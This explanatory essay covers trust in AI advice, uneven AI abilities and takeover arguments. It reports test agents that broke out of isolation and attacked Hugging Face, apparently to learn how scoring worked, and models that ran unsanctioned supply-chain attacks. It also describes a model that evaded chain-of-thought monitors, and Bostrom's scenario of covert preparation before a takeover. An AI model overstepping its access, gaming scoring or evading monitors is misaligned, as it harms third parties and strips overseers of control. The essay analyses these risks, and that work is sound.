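Some advice can't be checked, and the adviser has no relevant track record. A woman who asks an AI whether to leave a secure job and start a business will make this choice once or twice in her life, and she will never see how the other option would have gone. She has to judge the advice partly by whether the adviser seems to be trying to serve her interests. People take advice from old friends for this reason, even when the friends have no special expertise.

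An AI's friendly manner is poor evidence that it shares the user's aims, because developers can train a model to sound friendly whatever purpose its advice serves. Better evidence would come from cases where the user's interests conflict with the developer's. Researchers could ask a shop's AI assistant about a product that a rival sells for less, or ask a subscription service's chatbot whether to cancel. They could also mix these questions with ordinary requests, so that the model would be less likely to detect the test.

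An adviser who shares people's aims can still be wrong, as when a loving uncle gives terrible advice about pensions. Shared aims aren't always necessary either, since a company with no interest in its customers' welfare can sell them an accurate thermometer. Aims matter most when people can't tell whether the advice or product is good. An adviser with hidden aims could earn a good record on minor questions and then mislead people on an important one, so a good record is less reassuring when the adviser would gain a lot from being believed this time.

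### The cost of refusing

People who refuse good advice can expect to do worse, even when they have the right to refuse it. Suppose the patient who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm turns down the treatment because she dislikes taking advice from a machine. Her expected loss is then 1.8F, where F is the loss from a false alarm, compared with 0.8F if she has the treatment. By her own standards, refusing more than doubles her expected loss.

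In the bail study, New York's judges jailed about 26 of every 100 defendants. If the largest predicted improvement was real, about 11 of those 26 could have waited for trial at home with no increase in missed court dates. These defendants are presumed innocent, and even a short time in jail can lead someone to lose a job.

These gains come from a simulation in which everyone follows the algorithm. In 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score before deciding whom to release, but they did not have to follow it. The score was much simpler than the New York algorithm. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) found that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates did not become less common.

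Refusing to follow an AI is easiest to defend when the person who refuses also bears the consequences. A patient with a threshold of 33% who declines treatment accepts a risk to her own health. A judge who overrules a more accurate prediction puts the risk on a defendant or a future victim, so she owes them a better reason than confidence in her own judgement.

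## Does an AI have to surpass people in everything to be dangerous?

An AI doesn't have to be good at everything to do serious harm. If it were far better than people at breaking into computers, it could cut off a city's electricity even if it wrote dull essays and couldn't read a clock. The harm an uneven AI could do depends on which abilities it has and whether it can get the missing ones elsewhere.

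### Cognitive superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers", abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. The middle column below gives their uses, as summarised in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book. The last column adds what an AI with only that ability would probably still need.

| Superpower | Main uses | What the AI would still need |
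|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Computing power and time |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Somebody to carry out its plans |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support | A good plan for its supporters to follow |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, escaping human control | A way to affect things that computers don't control |
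| Technology research | Developing weapons and surveillance | Laboratories and factories |
| Economic productivity | Making money to pay for everything else | Protection from governments that could freeze its accounts |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that hacks better than any individual person doesn't have the hacking superpower if the world's security experts, with all their software, can still keep it out. Nobody has shown that any current AI meets this standard for any of the six superpowers.

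An AI with one superpower might use it to acquire others. Intelligence amplification is the most direct route, because the AI could give itself whatever skills it lacked. Members of the reading group pointed out that social manipulation might also be enough, since the AI could persuade human researchers to improve it. Hacking or business could provide the money to pay them. Strategy and technology research are less useful alone, because someone still has to carry out the plan or build the technology.

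These routes take time, and people may notice. One member of the group worried about an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it acquired much of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets first, and make people buy shares in person, on paper. Bostrom's takeover scenario addresses the risk of being noticed by including a period of covert preparation, when the AI pretends to be cooperative until it is strong enough to act openly. It would need to be good at planning and deception to get through that period, so even an AI that started with one superpower would probably need several abilities.

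This is much less true when people use an AI to do harm on purpose. An AI that designs weapons but can't plan, lie or do lab work is still dangerous if a government with strategists and laboratories uses it. Superiority in a single domain can be enough, and the AI doesn't have to exceed the rest of civilization at anything.

### Which weaknesses would protect people?

In their paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues argue that uneven abilities could make AI either more or less dangerous. A very uneven system may be unable to carry out a complicated plan without human help, so it is arguably less likely to escape human control than a system with more even abilities. They point out that catastrophic acts such as a biological attack rarely depend on one narrow skill. But a system that is superhuman in one domain and lacks common sense could cause an accident or help someone misuse it. They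 accept that researchers still have to test how jaggedness relates to actual harm.

They recommend tracking a model's best abilities and its general "floor", the level it reaches across all skills. A model whose floor stays at "Emerging", the lowest AI level in the grid described earlier, is unlikely to affect society much, because it needs some memory and planning to make use of its strengths. As the floor rises, dangerous strengths become more likely to appear. But tracking only the floor could miss a sudden jump in one domain, such as a model becoming able to find software flaws that threaten banks or power grids before anyone has improved their defences.

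A weakness protects people only if the AI can't get around it. Language models are bad at controlling robot hands, but one with a bank account could pay a person to do the physical work. It could also use other models for tasks it does badly. Morris and colleagues suggest that agents could consult profiles of different models' abilities to choose the best one for each task. This would help an agent organise a conference, but it would also give a group of models more even abilities than any one of them has alone. Weaknesses in long-term planning and in avoiding detection offer more protection, because they affect the whole operation and these tasks are harder to delegate.

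### Hacking as a test case

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

Each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps on many computers. AISI therefore built simulated networks, including The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed an attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. These success rates are very uncertain because there were so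 few attempts; six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

The simulated networks were also easier to attack than well-defended real ones. AISI notes that they had no active defenders or defensive software, and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. The attacks began with the attacker already inside the network. The results show that the best models can carry out a long attack when nobody is trying to stop them, which is worrying for the many organisations with weak defences.

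These abilities improved faster than AISI expected. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is an almost sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. In January, Morris and colleagues had warned about this kind of sudden jump.

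### OpenAI's "Critical" model

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, a level it had never assigned to a model before. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
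- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. In assessments led by human experts, it also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI ran the 20-flaw test with a special level of access for security work, so the results don't show what an ordinary user can get the model to do.

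Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more cautious. It concluded that attackers could use the model to do meaningful damage to real systems, but not to successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, because the two evaluations used different targets and OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify how well protected a "hardened" system must be. On shorter tasks, Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. Astra is therefore uneven even within hacking, and it is weak at a skill that an attacker would need against alert defenders.

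Reaching "Critical" is still far from having Bostrom's hacking superpower, which would require Astra to be better than all the world's defenders together. But Astra could surely cause great damage without that, since it would only have to get past the defenses of the systems it attacks.

### Can people simply refuse?

If an AI could only give advice, its skill at hacking or strategy would be harmless until somebody acted on what it recommended. People could protect themselves by refusing, as they often refuse advice that is better than their own judgement. This safeguard can fail if the AI persuades people to follow its advice, if competition pushes them to let the AI decide, or if the AI acts without asking.

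In short text conversations, AI has changed people's attitudes more than champion debaters could. Most of the effect wore off within months, but even brief persuasion could be enough to get someone to give an AI a password. Suppose an engineer rejects 99% of an AI's requests for internet access. If each decision is independent, the chance that he agrees to at least one of 100 requests is 63%. If two engineers must both agree, and they decide independently, the chance falls to about 1%. However, their decisions won't be independent if the same argument persuades them both.

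Competition can weaken people's refusal to delegate decisions to an AI, even when nobody has persuaded them that they should. A bank whose staff check every block its AI recommends will react to fraud more slowly than a rival whose AI blocks payments on its own. Both banks might prefer that neither delegated the decision, but each could lose customers if it were the only one to keep human checks. Delegating may even look responsible, since human review can make a very accurate AI's decisions less accurate.

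Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A developer that left out such safeguards could offer a more convenient product. Still, developers sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks in the summer and held back certain larger training runs for longer, but only after its own agents had attacked another company.

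### Agents that don't ask

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

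The agents never presented the attack as a recommendation, so nobody at OpenAI had a chance to refuse it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on July 20, a week after the attack had ended. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that agents can do real harm without being better than people at everything, and that people can't protect themselves by refusing when they don't know what an agent is doing.

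OpenAI later used the incident to design a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests. Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack, never attempted one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

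On September 28, AISI reported the opposite result from a different test, in which Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or services that the victim relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. Good behaviour in a test modelled on the last incident is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a different situation, much as KataGo's defences against known attacks failed against new ones.

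The problem has also appeared outside OpenAI's testing. In August, AISI reported that an agent had behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of AISI's routine hacking tests, which covered seven models and 122 runs.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think people worry too much about how intelligent AI is. In a passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they argue that what matters is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. In a related objection, the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have much larger and more complex brains than mice, but they haven't taken over the world.

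The critique replies that intelligence has always been correlated with power. The most powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they can hire clever people, and an AI could hire both people and other AIs. This is true, but hiring requires money, and somebody has to give the AI a bank account or fail to stop it from getting one. So Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that intelligence helps and still argue that institutions control how much power it brings.

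In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it.
2. There are many steps between a new capability and its effects on society, so companies, regulators and users have many chances to intervene.
3. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.
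4. People can keep AI under control even if it doesn't share their aims, and this doesn't require any scientific breakthrough.

The Hugging Face incident is a serious problem for step 1, because the agents did their damage during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. Hacking is also a problem for step 3, because passwords and access permissions are limits outside the system, and an AI that is good enough at hacking can remove them without improving its own design. Laws, budgets and locked doors are harder to hack, though a persuasive AI might get people to remove those limits.

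The incident gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support on step 4. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for released products would have prevented the attack. Its remedies, which included isolating training systems better and monitoring agents more closely, are mostly ordinary engineering. OpenAI had workable controls but had failed to apply them where the danger arose.

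But some controls may become less effective as models improve. OpenAI monitors its agents partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to write anything incriminating. When researchers asked Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors. These results come mostly from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, so they don't show that it hides its reasoning in normal use. But they make it harder to be confident that control will remain an engineering problem with known solutions.

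Even if AI systems acquire power, people won't necessarily lose control of the world. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "power" for anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. An AI that earned a million dollars would have gained power in this sense, with little effect on humanity. Someone who predicts a takeover also has to argue that AI systems gaining some power would lead to people losing most of theirs.

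### How speculative is the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by pursuing aims people didn't intend, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that its true probability may be zero, and research could find out whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid, YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements showed which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different because war depends on events and decisions that nobody can foresee.

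*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI risk is more like the risk of nuclear war. Both comparisons fit part of the problem. Research might establish whether a particular model has hidden aims, but not whether some company will release a dangerous model in five years. Nor is it reasonable to wait just because a risk is called speculative. Astronomers kept measuring YR4's path because a 2% chance of impact was worth taking seriously.

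### Long plans and small errors

Another reason for doubt is that an uneven AI may be too unreliable to complete a long plan. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 60% of its attempts. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, its success rate at each step would be about 98.4%, because 0.984³² is about 0.6. At that rate, it would complete a plan ten times as long only 0.6% of the time. Taking over the world would presumably require many more steps, some of them in domains where the AI was much weaker.

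This calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the plan, but a competent agent can notice a mistake and try another way, or start again. With 1,000 independent attempts at a plan that works 0.6% of the time, the chance of at least one success is more than 99%.

How much an AI's unreliability protects people therefore depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A wrong password guess may have none, but a failed attempt to seize a power grid would alert its operators, who could disconnect the grid from the internet and warn others. AISI's simulated networks left out such consequences, so they can't measure how well a model would do with only one or two chances. Adding defenders who respond to alerts would test the argument much better than adding more steps.

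Unreliable AI could also cause a disaster without completing any plan. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original essay that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. That gives companies a reason to fix frequent, expensive errors, but less reason to prevent a rare one that would mostly harm other people. For example, an agent might work perfectly for a year and then damage a hospital's computers.

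### Skill without judgement

Morris and colleagues use the name "Golem Problem" for a system that has superhuman skill in a narrow domain but too little common sense to use it safely. In Jewish folklore, a golem is a clay figure that obeys orders, in some stories too literally. METR's account of the Hugging Face incident fits this description fairly well. The agents were skilled enough to break into a company's systems, and they apparently did it to learn how a test was scored.

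More skill wouldn't necessarily give an AI better judgement. High intelligence may be compatible with almost any goal, and progress in ethics may lag behind progress in engineering because nobody can check the answers to ethical questions. The better an AI is at finding ways to reach a target, the more harm it can do if the target leaves out something important. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to shorten its waiting list. An AI with poor scheduling skills would achieve little, but a brilliant one might find that the quickest method is to remove the patients least likely to complain.

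The bad judgement can also come from people. An AI might obey a minister who orders it to disable a neighbouring country's banks. Or it might warn her that the attack would spread to her own country's hospitals, and she might ignore the warning.

### Ignoring a good warning

A policy of distrusting AI would protect people from its bad advice but also make them reject its sound warnings. When Astra found two unknown software flaws during testing, OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. If the maintainers refused to act on anything an AI found, the flaws would remain until someone else, possibly a criminal, discovered them.

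The threshold used earlier for medical decisions applies here too. Suppose investigating a false report wastes one day of work, while leaving a real flaw in place does as much harm as losing 999 days of work. The maintainers should investigate whenever the chance that the report is right exceeds 1/1,000. They can test for the flaw themselves, so they don't have to trust the AI.

Some warnings are harder to check in time. An AI might tell the operators of a power grid that an attack has begun and they should shut the grid down at once. Ignoring a true warning could be disastrous, but obeying a false one would cause a blackout, which could be what a dishonest AI or a human attacker wanted. The operators could work out in advance which independent sensors to consult and which precautions they can quickly reverse, such as isolating one substation while they check the rest.
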